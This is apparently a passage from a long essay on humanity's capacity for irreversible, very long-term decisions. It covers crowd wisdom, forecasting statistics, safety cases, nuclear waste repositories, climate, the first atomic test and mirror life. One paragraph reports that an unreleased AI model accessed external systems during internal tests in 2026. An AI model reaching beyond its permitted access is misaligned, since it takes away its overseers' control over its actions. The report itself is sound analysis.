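A population of wise people could still decide foolishly. In *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020) argue that wise reasoning depends on the situation and the social setting as well as on the person. A president who reasons wisely in a quiet laboratory might reason poorly with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning.

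Groups can also be wiser than their members. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of Crowds to Address Global Problems* presents a simple model in which each person's judgement is a random draw from a distribution. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel, and the average of 10,000 estimates has a typical error 1% as large as one person's. But people who read the same newspapers and share the same assumptions make similar errors. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the typical error of the average of *n* estimates is √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) times one person's. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging ten estimates reduces the error to 44% of one person's, and averaging 10,000 reduces it only to 32%.

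A group's wisdom also depends on who talks to whom. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* reports that the same behaviour could promote or undermine a group's wisdom, depending on the structure of its network. The researchers measured how people across the political spectrum express and respond to knowledge, built a computer model from the results, and confirmed the finding in experiments. Individual wisdom scores leave out that structure. They also leave out who has power, so the average wisdom of eight billion people is a poor guide to a decision that a few governments and companies make.

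More useful evidence may come from studying how groups decide. Grossmann and Weststrate write in *Navigating the Unknown* that wisdom research has moved from describing rare wise individuals to identifying the processes that support sound judgement under uncertainty. A parliament, for example, can build humility into its procedures by requiring members to hear the case against a proposal before they vote.

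Jamie McQuilkin created the Intergenerational Solidarity Index to score countries on how much they invest or sacrifice for the wellbeing of future generations. The revised 2020 version, which Roman Krznaric's *About the Index* explains, has three environmental, three economic and three social indicators, including forest cover, savings and the number of primary pupils per teacher. The index averages the indicators within each group and then takes the geometric mean of the three groups, so a country cannot easily make up for neglecting one of them. A country with group scores of 90, 90 and 10 would get 43, whereas an ordinary average would give it 63. A tenth indicator lowers the scores of countries that produce a lot of fossil fuel.

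Roman Krznaric's page *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* ranks Iceland first of 122 countries, with 85.7 out of 100, followed by Sweden and Nepal. The United States is 62nd with 52.5. Norway came first in the original 2018 version and 26th in the revised one, which added the fossil-fuel penalty. Norwegians' concern for future generations probably didn't change much in two years, so the fall mostly shows how much the ranking depends on what the index counts.

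The index doesn't measure intentions, although its definition of solidarity requires them. Iceland gets much of its energy from geothermal heat and rivers, which it would have whether or not its people cared about the future. Krznaric also intends the index to measure only solidarity within nations, because some policies that help a country's own descendants harm everybody else's. The index doesn't measure how a country makes dangerous decisions, either. A country would get the same score whether one person or fifty had to agree to launch its nuclear weapons.

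### Why a good record proves so little

Engineers can estimate how often something fails by testing it many times. If the chance of failure is *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with zero failures at the 95% confidence level. For small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

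| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Eighty-one years have passed since 1945 without a large nuclear war. If each year counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the annual risk of 3/81, or 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of getting through a century without such a war would be about 2%. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone. The years are also not really independent, since the same leaders, weapons and alliances continue from one to the next.

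Nobody has observed the full results of a decision that lasts millions of years. Running 3,000 trials of a million years each, one after another, would take three billion years. The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from history, because anyone alive to count humanity's past extinctions will find none, however high the risk was.

Bayesian statistics, which combines evidence with a starting assumption, does not remove the problem. Laplace's rule of succession, for instance, starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, it gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next trial fails. With no trials, that chance is one half, which comes entirely from the starting assumption and not from any evidence about humanity.

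### Judging one's own judgement

People also have to use their own judgement to decide whether their judgement is good. The Berlin test has this problem on a small scale, because the raters compare each answer with an ideal response and may need some wisdom themselves to recognise one. The two raters' scores correlated at only 0.47 on the criterion about a person's age and circumstances. Glück and colleagues suggest that students may be worse raters than middle-aged academics, but there is no independent standard for checking the academics.

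The scoring may also favour the values of the people who designed it. One idealised answer that Glück and colleagues use as an illustration includes the thought that in conflicts over personal goals, no single person is ever right. That is sensible advice for a married couple who disagree about work and family, but an abolitionist in 1780 who told a slaveholder he was simply wrong might have lost marks for it. *Wisdom and value orientations*, a study that used the same test, is subtitled "Just a projection of our own beliefs?"

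Self-examination is still useful for finding faults. A person can learn from their diary that they keep breaking promises, and a government can notice that two of its forecasts contradict each other. Even a poor judge can see such plain failures, but a poor judge who finds no faults may have missed them. Self-examination can therefore give good evidence that humanity is unready, but only weak evidence that it is ready.

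Even if people's judgement is poor, they need not distrust their judgement that they are unready, because recognising that one can't do something often takes much less skill than doing it. Somebody with no medical training can be quite sure that he should not remove an appendix.

Comparisons avoid some of the circularity of people judging their own wisdom. A kitchen scale that reads fifty grams too high still shows which of two bags of flour is heavier. But this works only if the error is the same for both bags, and people tend to judge themselves more kindly than their rivals. They would also judge their descendants by present values, so a future society that had corrected a serious moral mistake might seem to them to have gone badly wrong. An AI might serve as an outside judge, but people would have to rely on their own judgment to decide whether to trust it.

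### What can stand in for a test

One partial remedy is back-testing, or trying a method on past cases with known results. Historians could list decisions that earlier generations expected to matter for a century, then check how well those generations foresaw the effects, chose their aims and corrected their mistakes. They would have to make the list before looking at the results, to avoid picking only famous disasters.

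If historians examined fifty such decisions and found no disasters, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. If they found ten disasters, the estimated rate would be 20%, which is 200 times the limit for a choice that allows only 1 failure in 1,000. Back-testing is therefore much better at showing that past generations were inadequate than at showing that they were adequate. One could fairly reply that people have since learned from those mistakes. The historians would also judge past moral errors, such as the acceptance of slavery, by today's values, so they could not discover any moral error that people still make.

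Another approach is to measure how well people do over short periods and extrapolate. Forecasters already score their predictions, mostly over a few years. Suppose their forecasts score 0.8 at one year and 0.4 at ten, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. If the score halves every nine years, it will be about 0.0004 at a hundred years. If it halves with each tenfold increase in time, it will be 0.2. Both curves fit the two measurements, yet they differ by a factor of about 500 after a century. A million years is 10,000 times longer than a century.

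Extrapolation works better when a decision's effects stop changing early. If a regime would be almost impossible to remove after fifty years, someone who could predict those fifty years would know a good deal about the next million years. But the forecaster would still have to know that the regime had become that hard to remove, and no past case could confirm it.

The remaining option is to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an irreversible step. Some dangerous industries already do something similar with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, health services and the managers of high-rise buildings now use them too.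 Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their AI safety frameworks.

A safety case can sometimes replace thousands of trials with an argument based on how the system works. Suppose an accident can happen only if three barriers fail at once. If each fails at most one time in ten, and they fail independently, then all three fail together at most one time in 1,000. Supporting that figure would take about thirty failure-free tests of each barrier, rather than 3,000 of the whole system. This method works less well for humanity's four capacities, because they are much less independent than steel barriers. One popular ideology could distort a society's forecasts, its moral views and its elections at the same time.

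Feakins and colleagues think that most work on safety cases for AI uses the name but leaves out much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. Work on AI has concentrated on release, when a developer argues that its tests have found nothing dangerous. The researchers note that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever its writers already wanted to do.

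Some writers on AI want reviewers to also read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. But when a choice is permanent, it seems worth paying someone to argue against it, because the people proposing it have a strong incentive to overlook its faults.

A burden of proof is also weak if the proposer decides when the proof is sufficient. In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI put safety before speed by pausing,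 but it was also rewriting its own safety rules at the time. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

Finally, a burden of proof needs a safe default. When a regulator refuses to license a reactor, the country can usually get its electricity elsewhere. But giving up a powerful technology could also be a permanent mistake, so the burden should be heaviest for whichever option is hardest to reverse. A permanent ban on advanced AI would also need a strong case, while a pause of a few years would need a weaker one, provided that people could end the pause and nothing irreversible was likely to happen during it.

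## How have societies handled decisions on this timescale so far?

Governments have made formal rules for the next million years at least once, for nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for far longer than any state has lasted. *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, gives half-lives of over two million years for neptunium-237 and seventeen million for iodine-129. Scientists considered burying the waste in polar ice and firing it into the Sun before most settled on burying it deep in rock.

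### Yucca Mountain

In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of America's nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had to find a site and build a repository, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set radiation limits, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether to license the repository. The department narrowed the candidates to three, in Texas, Washington state and Nevada. Studying three sites proved slow and expensive, so in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection.

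The department planned to put 70,000 tonnes of waste in tunnels 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. Metal packages under drip shields would keep water away from the waste for thousands of years, and the dry rock would slow any later leaks. The department did not intend to seal the tunnels until decades or even centuries after the first waste went in. Several generations could therefore have decided to remove the waste, but nobody could have recovered material that had already reached the groundwater.

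In 1992 Congress ordered the EPA to write a rule specifically for Yucca Mountain, based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. A National Research Council committee gave that advice in *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995). It concluded that the local geology would stay stable enough for scientists to assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository for about a million years. They could also put bounds on the effects of climate change, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. The committee expected the greatest risk to people to come tens to hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or even later, and recommended that the safety standard cover that period.

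The committee was willing to assess the rock for a million years, but it was far less confident about human behaviour. It found no scientific basis for predicting the institutions or technology of future societies, or for judging how long markers, monuments and records would keep people away from the site. It also thought nobody could estimate the chance that someone would drill into the waste even within 10,000 years, partly because nobody knows which minerals people will want by then.

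Regulators still needed some idea of who would live nearby, because a leak harms people only if it reaches them. The committee advised them to make reasonable assumptions where they could not forecast. For drilling, it suggested imagining one borehole that passed through a canister into the aquifer below, and checking that the repository would still be safe enough. For ordinary leaks, it suggested using present-day knowledge and "cautious, but reasonable, assumptions" about where people would live and what they would eat and drink. But one member, Thomas Pigford, thought the proposed methods for estimating exposure were flawed, unscientific and too lenient, according to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995).

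The EPA's rule defined a hypothetical person who lived near the site and whose habits would expose them to a fairly high dose of radiation. The Department of Energy had to vary the geology, water and climate in its models but hold society, human biology and technology constant. This is a sensible way to compare repository designs, but it describes what would happen to a present-day Nevadan living in the distant future. The people who actually live there then may have a cure for cancer, or may not know what radiation is.

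### The 10,000-year limit

In 2001 the EPA rejected the committee's advice about timing. It limited the radiation dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and set no limit after that, though the department still had to calculate and publish later doses. (Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The EPA argued that longer projections were too unreliable to regulate by. It already used 10,000 years for other hazardous waste, as many foreign programmes did for theirs, and it thought a shorter period would focus attention on things people could control, such as the repository's design.

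Ten thousand years is twice as long as recorded history, but that period would have ended well before the risk was expected to peak. About 99.7% of any neptunium-237 in the mountain would not yet have decayed. A repository could therefore have met the standard merely by delaying its leaks until the period was over.

Nevada and several environmental groups sued. Someone who challenges a rule in an American court usually has to show that it injures them personally, but most of the people the waste could harm will not be born for thousands of years. The groups relied on Ed Goedhart, who lived eighteen miles from the mountain. The judges accepted that the waste might not reach his community's water for thousands of years, but held that living next to 70,000 tonnes of it was enough harm to allow the challenge. Jonas had complained that people who do not yet exist have no lobby. The court considered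 their interests in this case because a living man happened to share them.

In July 2004 the court struck down the 10,000-year limit because the EPA had not followed the Academy's advice, as Congress required. The judges were enforcing an act of Congress. They did not find that the standards failed to protect people, as the EPA later pointed out, and they left open how much people today owe to distant generations. Both sides claimed victory, according to Physics Today's *Court rules against 10 000 year radiation safety standard at Yucca Mountain*. The energy secretary was pleased that the court had dismissed every challenge to the choice of site, while Nevada's attorney general said the ruling had stopped the project "in its tracks".

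Four years later, the EPA (2008) issued its final rule, which kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then until a million years after disposal. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, objected in *New Yucca Rule Would Allow Equivalent of 1700 Chest Xrays* (2008) that a lifetime at the higher limit would cause one cancer for every 125 people exposed. It added that the EPA had said for decades that 100 millirem was too much.

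The experts of 1995 had described 100 millirem a year as the generally accepted limit for all man-made sources except medicine, and said that countries typically allowed 10 to 30 millirem of that for nuclear waste. The EPA's new rule therefore let a single repository use up the whole allowance of anyone living more than 10,000 years from now. The rule also departed from a principle of fairness between generations, under which people should not impose risks on later generations that they would not accept themselves. The experts had mentioned this principle but left it to society to decide whether to adopt it.

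The looser limit permits a dose nearly seven times larger, and its best defence is that estimates become less reliable over time. That is a poor reason on its own, because an uncertain estimate may be too low as well as too high.

The regulator, the NRC, accepted the Department of Energy's licence application for review in 2008. Two years later Barack Obama's administration tried to withdraw it, and Congress stopped paying for the project. A court ordered the NRC to resume work with the money it had left. Its staff finished their review in 2015 and found that the design would meet most of the requirements, but that the government still lacked rights to some of the land and water. The NRC has not ruled on the application.

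Meanwhile the waste has stayed near the reactors that produced it. The country had about 49,000 tonnes of spent fuel in 2003 and, according to the Government Accountability Office, about 86,000 tonnes by 2021, more than Yucca Mountain was meant to hold. Surface storage leaves every other option open, but it is safe only while someone guards the containers and replaces them when they wear out. The experts of 1995 had said that nobody could count on such care in the long run.

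### Onkalo

Finland began planning for its nuclear waste in 1983, a year after the American law. Posiva, which is owned by the two companies that run Finland's reactors, built a repository called Onkalo 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, on the west coast. It began digging in 2004, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura*, and obtained a construction licence in 2015. The government licensed Onkalo to operate on 22 October 2026. Posiva's announcement, *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), describes this as the world's first operating licence for the final disposal of spent fuel.

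The Finnish municipality of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, held a legal veto over the repository. Its council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and Parliament approved the project by 159 votes to 3 the following year.

Posiva will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a thick copper shell, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and eventually fill in the tunnels. It claims that the sealed canisters and a few metres of rock will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). Finnish regulations handle uncertainty about how people will live differently from the American ones. They limit the dose to nearby residents for at least several thousand years. After that, they limit how much radioactive material may escape into the environment, so nobody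 has to guess how people will live that far in the future.

Posiva had to convince the safety regulator, STUK, that its repository was safe before the government could grant an operating licence. STUK and its outside experts had put more than 250 person-years into the project since 2000, according to *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (STUK, 2026). The ministry had wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline three times, partly because Posiva had replaced the clay in its original design and had to show that the new one would work. In December 2025 STUK was still waiting for that evidence, according to its *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal of spent nuclear fuel can begin once it is known to be safe"). STUK approved the application in August 2026.

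Posiva cannot bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the plant, and the company has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, and expects to continue until the 2120s. Within ten years it must give STUK an updated case for the repository's long-term safety. After Posiva closes the site, the state will take responsibility for the fuel and receive the records. Before closure, engineers could fix a fault or bring canisters back up. They could probably still do so afterwards, at great expense, if they knew where the canisters were.

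Swedish engineers developed the same basic design, but some researchers at Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology argued that the copper could corrode faster than the designers assumed, even without oxygen. In 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve a similar repository until the developer had resolved doubts about the copper. The government asked for more evidence and approved the repository in 2022. Finland and Sweden have both accepted the design, although neither could confirm in advance that it was right to do so.

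The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti spent three years in Finland studying experts who assessed Onkalo's safety, and described them in his book *Deep Time Reckoning*. According to *A million years into the future* (Crease, 2021), a review of the book, the experts combined computer models of the climate, the shoreline, plant growth, ecosystems and the human population. They also looked for old objects and places that might show how materials and landscapes change, such as Roman nails, 2,100-year-old Chinese bodies, cannons from a seventeenth-century Swedish warship and the traces of a 73-million-year-old crater.

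These comparisons partly make up for the lack of a 100,000-year experiment. But a seventeenth-century cannon has lasted less than 0.5 per cent of that time. Archaeologists also find mainly the objects that survived, so the nails that rusted away completely are missing from the evidence.

Ialenti was more interested in the experts' attempt to think so far ahead than in their conclusions. He thinks other people could learn to think this way, and suggests lessons on the history of the universe and studying how the Catholic Church has preserved itself. Crease notes that Ialenti admitted the limits of his evidence, which came from about two dozen experts at one firm with ties to the nuclear industry. Finland is also thinly populated, and Finns trust scientists more than most people do.

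Ialenti's fieldwork shows that a small group of specialists can spend years thinking about the very distant future when a law requires it and someone pays them. It is much weaker evidence that a whole society could learn to think this way. The local veto may explain part of Finland's success, but Finland also had far less waste to bury, and Eurajoki already depended on the nuclear industry. A veto for Nevada would probably have stopped Yucca Mountain sooner without producing another site.

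### Carbon dioxide and extinct species

People have changed the climate for thousands of years to come without choosing to. They burned coal, oil and gas for heat and power, and carbon dioxide was a by-product. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. In 1957 the oceanographers Roger Revelle and Hans Suess wrote that humanity was carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment", and in 1965 scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about rising carbon dioxide. None of them knew in detail how long the effects would last.

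*Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer et al., 2009) compared several models of what happens to carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The oceans absorb most of it over 200 to 2,000 years, leaving 20% to 35% in the air. Reactions with carbonate minerals remove more over the following 3,000 to 7,000 years, and the weathering of other rocks removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years.

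Sea level also responds slowly to warming. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that it would rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and by 19 to 22 metres with 5°C of warming. It would keep rising after that. If everyone stopped emitting carbon dioxide, temperatures would stay roughly the same for centuries. Machines might one day remove enough of it from the air to cool the planet, but a melted ice sheet could still take many thousands of years to grow back.

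Governments have known enough to make deliberate choices about the climate since at least 1992, when they agreed a treaty to prevent dangerous interference with it. But about 42% of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 dates from 1990 or later. Ignorance therefore explains only part of the problem. During the later emissions, governments and consumers knew about the harm and mostly preferred cheap energy.

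Extinctions last even longer. *Delayed Biological Recovery from Extinctions throughout the Fossil Record* (Kirchner and Weil, 2000) found that the appearance of new groups of organisms peaked about ten million years after extinctions did. *Mammal diversity will take millions of years to recover from the current biodiversity crisis* (Davis, Faurby and Svenning, 2018) estimates that even if extinctions fell to their natural rate within fifty years, evolution would need three to five million years to restore today's mammal diversity, and five to seven million to restore what existed before modern humans spread. Both studies measure how long it takes to regain diversity, because the lost species themselves will never evolve again, though biologists may someday recreate a few from preserved DNA.

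The hunters who helped wipe out mammoths could not have known any of this. Farmers who clear a forest today could find out, but few intend to destroy a species, and each causes only a small part of the loss.

In 1978 Congress created a committee of senior officials to make such choices openly, with the power to let a federal project go ahead even if it would drive a species extinct. In one of its first cases, the committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which seemed likely to wipe out a small fish called the snail darter. Its members unanimously concluded that the dam was not worth finishing even on economic grounds. Congress exempted the dam anyway a few months later. The fish survived in other rivers where biologists had moved some of them, and biologists later found more elsewhere.

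### The first atomic test

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb would make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei fused. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found reasons to think this could not happen.

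The fullest calculation now public is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, but draws on earlier work. The physicists compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. They deliberately assumed that fusion was easier than they thought it was, and the losses were still larger at every temperature.

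They called the ratio of energy losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, and they described this fall as the "only disquieting feature". No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anything like that temperature, and the ratio left out another way of losing energy that would have increased the margin. They judged it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

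Very few people weighed this risk. They included the group at Berkeley, Oppenheimer's superior Arthur Compton, some physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. It is unclear whether Roosevelt or Truman heard about it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside scientists from checking the calculations, and the billions of people at risk had no say. The test went ahead in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 without igniting the air, which would have been irreversible.

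Some of the best-known stories about the episode have little evidence behind them. Many writers report that the scientists agreed to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. No known calculation from the time produced such a probability, and Bethe later denied that there had been any chance at all. The director of *Oppenheimer* (2023) invented the scene in which Oppenheimer takes the problem to Albert Einstein. There is better evidence that Enrico Fermi offered bets before the test on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico, because Groves told the story in his memoirs. However, Groves published them seventeen years later, and Fermi may well have been joking.

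The physicists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but being right once is limited evidence that their methods were safe. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

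Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why such errors matter for very small risks. The total risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the chance of disaster if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is flawed. Suppose a sound argument would rule out disaster, one argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and disaster would follow in one of every 100 flawed cases. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, about three times the limit in Buck's article, and all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Secrecy ruled out an outside check, which would have lowered that risk.

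### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one. They included two Nobel laureates and some researchers who had previously hoped to create mirror cells.

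Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria either. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. They doubted that anyone could get rid of them after that. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

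Other scientists object that the danger is speculative and that broad restrictions could hold back useful work, since mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs. The *Science* group did not propose restricting work on individual mirror molecules. Deciding where to draw the line between these molecules and a whole mirror cell is harder, because some of the tools for making better drugs would also help researchers build a mirror cell.

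In 2025 scientists, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to draw the line on mirror life research. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The committee can only advise governments, so the restraint depends heavily on scientists and funders keeping to it voluntarily. They had little to give up when they began, because no laboratory was close to success and few careers or companies depended on continuing. The physicists of 1945, by contrast, had to discuss the risk from their work in secret during a war.

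### Comparing the cases

In these cases people could forecast physical effects much further ahead than social ones. American scientists were willing to assess the rock under Yucca Mountain for a million years, but the political decision to use it lasted 23 years, from 1987 to 2010. Posiva makes claims about the next 100,000 years but won't say when it will bury its first canister. Rock changes slowly, and elections and geologists' publications don't affect how it changes. Physical forecasts can also go badly wrong, as the one for Bikini did, but physicists could at least measure that error and correct it.

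Decisions about nuclear waste are easier than many others with very long effects, because engineers can partly avoid having to predict society. They can choose a place where few people live and a design that needs no guards. A government deciding how to regulate advanced AI cannot do the same, because human behaviour is most of what it needs to predict.

How much care people took also bore little relation to what was at stake. A leak at Yucca Mountain would mainly threaten people who drank the local groundwater, yet the site received decades of study, a special act of Congress and a rule covering a million years. Carbon dioxide affects every coast on Earth, but for most of the time people have been emitting it, nobody was responsible for deciding how much was acceptable. Nuclear waste may have received more attention because it frightens people, sits in known places and belongs to identifiable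 companies that governments can make pay.

Very long projects are uncommon, and few of their founders seem to have planned for the full length. *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) lists some that took more than 1,000 years. People built Stonehenge in stages over about 1,500 years and the Great Wall of China over about 2,000. The builders of Stonehenge probably had no completion date in mind, and successive dynasties extended the wall because each had invaders to keep out. The descendants of Confucius have kept up his family tree for 2,500 years. Haqq-Misra found few, if any, projects that had produced useful knowledge for others over such a period.

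An essay on the website Edge suggests that planning far ahead has become harder. Medieval masons worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish because they expected their grandchildren to live much as they did. People today know that the Sun has billions of years left, but they expect so much change within a century that they can plan sensibly only for shorter periods. The engineers working on Finland's nuclear waste repository are an exception, and they expect to need another hundred years to finish filling it.

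## How far ahead can people predict the effects of what they do?

The very long-term effects of most choices depend on what people do afterwards, which is harder to predict than how rock will behave. The longest careful test of political forecasts covers only 25 years, and a million years is 40,000 times longer.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose staff make forecasts about the grants they recommend. He found very little he could use, as he explained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

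Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be. Others are precise enough to score, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would be at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Researchers who tried to score a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 or older in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

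It is also hard to know how much credit a correct forecast deserves. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so researchers often can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. Forecasters could also look good by predicting only easy things. To detect this, researchers need to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the previous trend, and they usually can't. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.

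Muehlhauser found no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems. Most of the debate therefore relied on anecdotes. Believers in long-range forecasting listed predictions that had come true, and skeptics listed famous failures.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Muehlhauser pointed to one set of forecasts that might help. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked experts to forecast events up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts would come due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and thank Muehlhauser for prodding them to write it.

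Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and officially declare that it had one within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally.

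They gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One was to always predict no change. The other was to always give the proportion of cases in which change occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

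| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" rule | True-proportion rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

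The forecasters beat both rules on borders over every time span, and on nuclear weapons over ten and 25 years. They did not beat either rule on nuclear weapons over five years, when almost nothing had changed and a forecast of "no change" was very hard to improve on.

Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Nuclear experts gave the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. They gave the countries that did not an average chance of 9%, compared with 13% from non-experts. On borders, the experts gave the changes that happened an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%.

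This is evidence that people can foresee some political events 25 years ahead, but it is narrow. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the nuclear changes. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. But most forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions, so people who took more care might do better.

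Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. Soon after fifty years, the border forecasters would do no better than someone who always says 50%, while the nuclear experts would still do better after a hundred. Always saying 50% is easy to beat when change is rare, since even the "no change" rule scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons over 25 years. The same kind of curve drawn through the experts' rounded nuclear scores at five and 25 years reaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, after very roughly 600 years. That estimate is generous and too uncertain to rely on, and it is still less than a thousandth of a million years.

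The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts put it at 5% within ten years and the others at 13%, so the experts scored better when nobody used one. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse over the ten-year and 25-year questions, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73. So a single event, which may have come close to happening, determines which group looks wiser on the study's most important question. Both groups put the chance within a century at about 40%. People will know by 2097 whether it happened, but one outcome will not show whether 40% was a sensible estimate.

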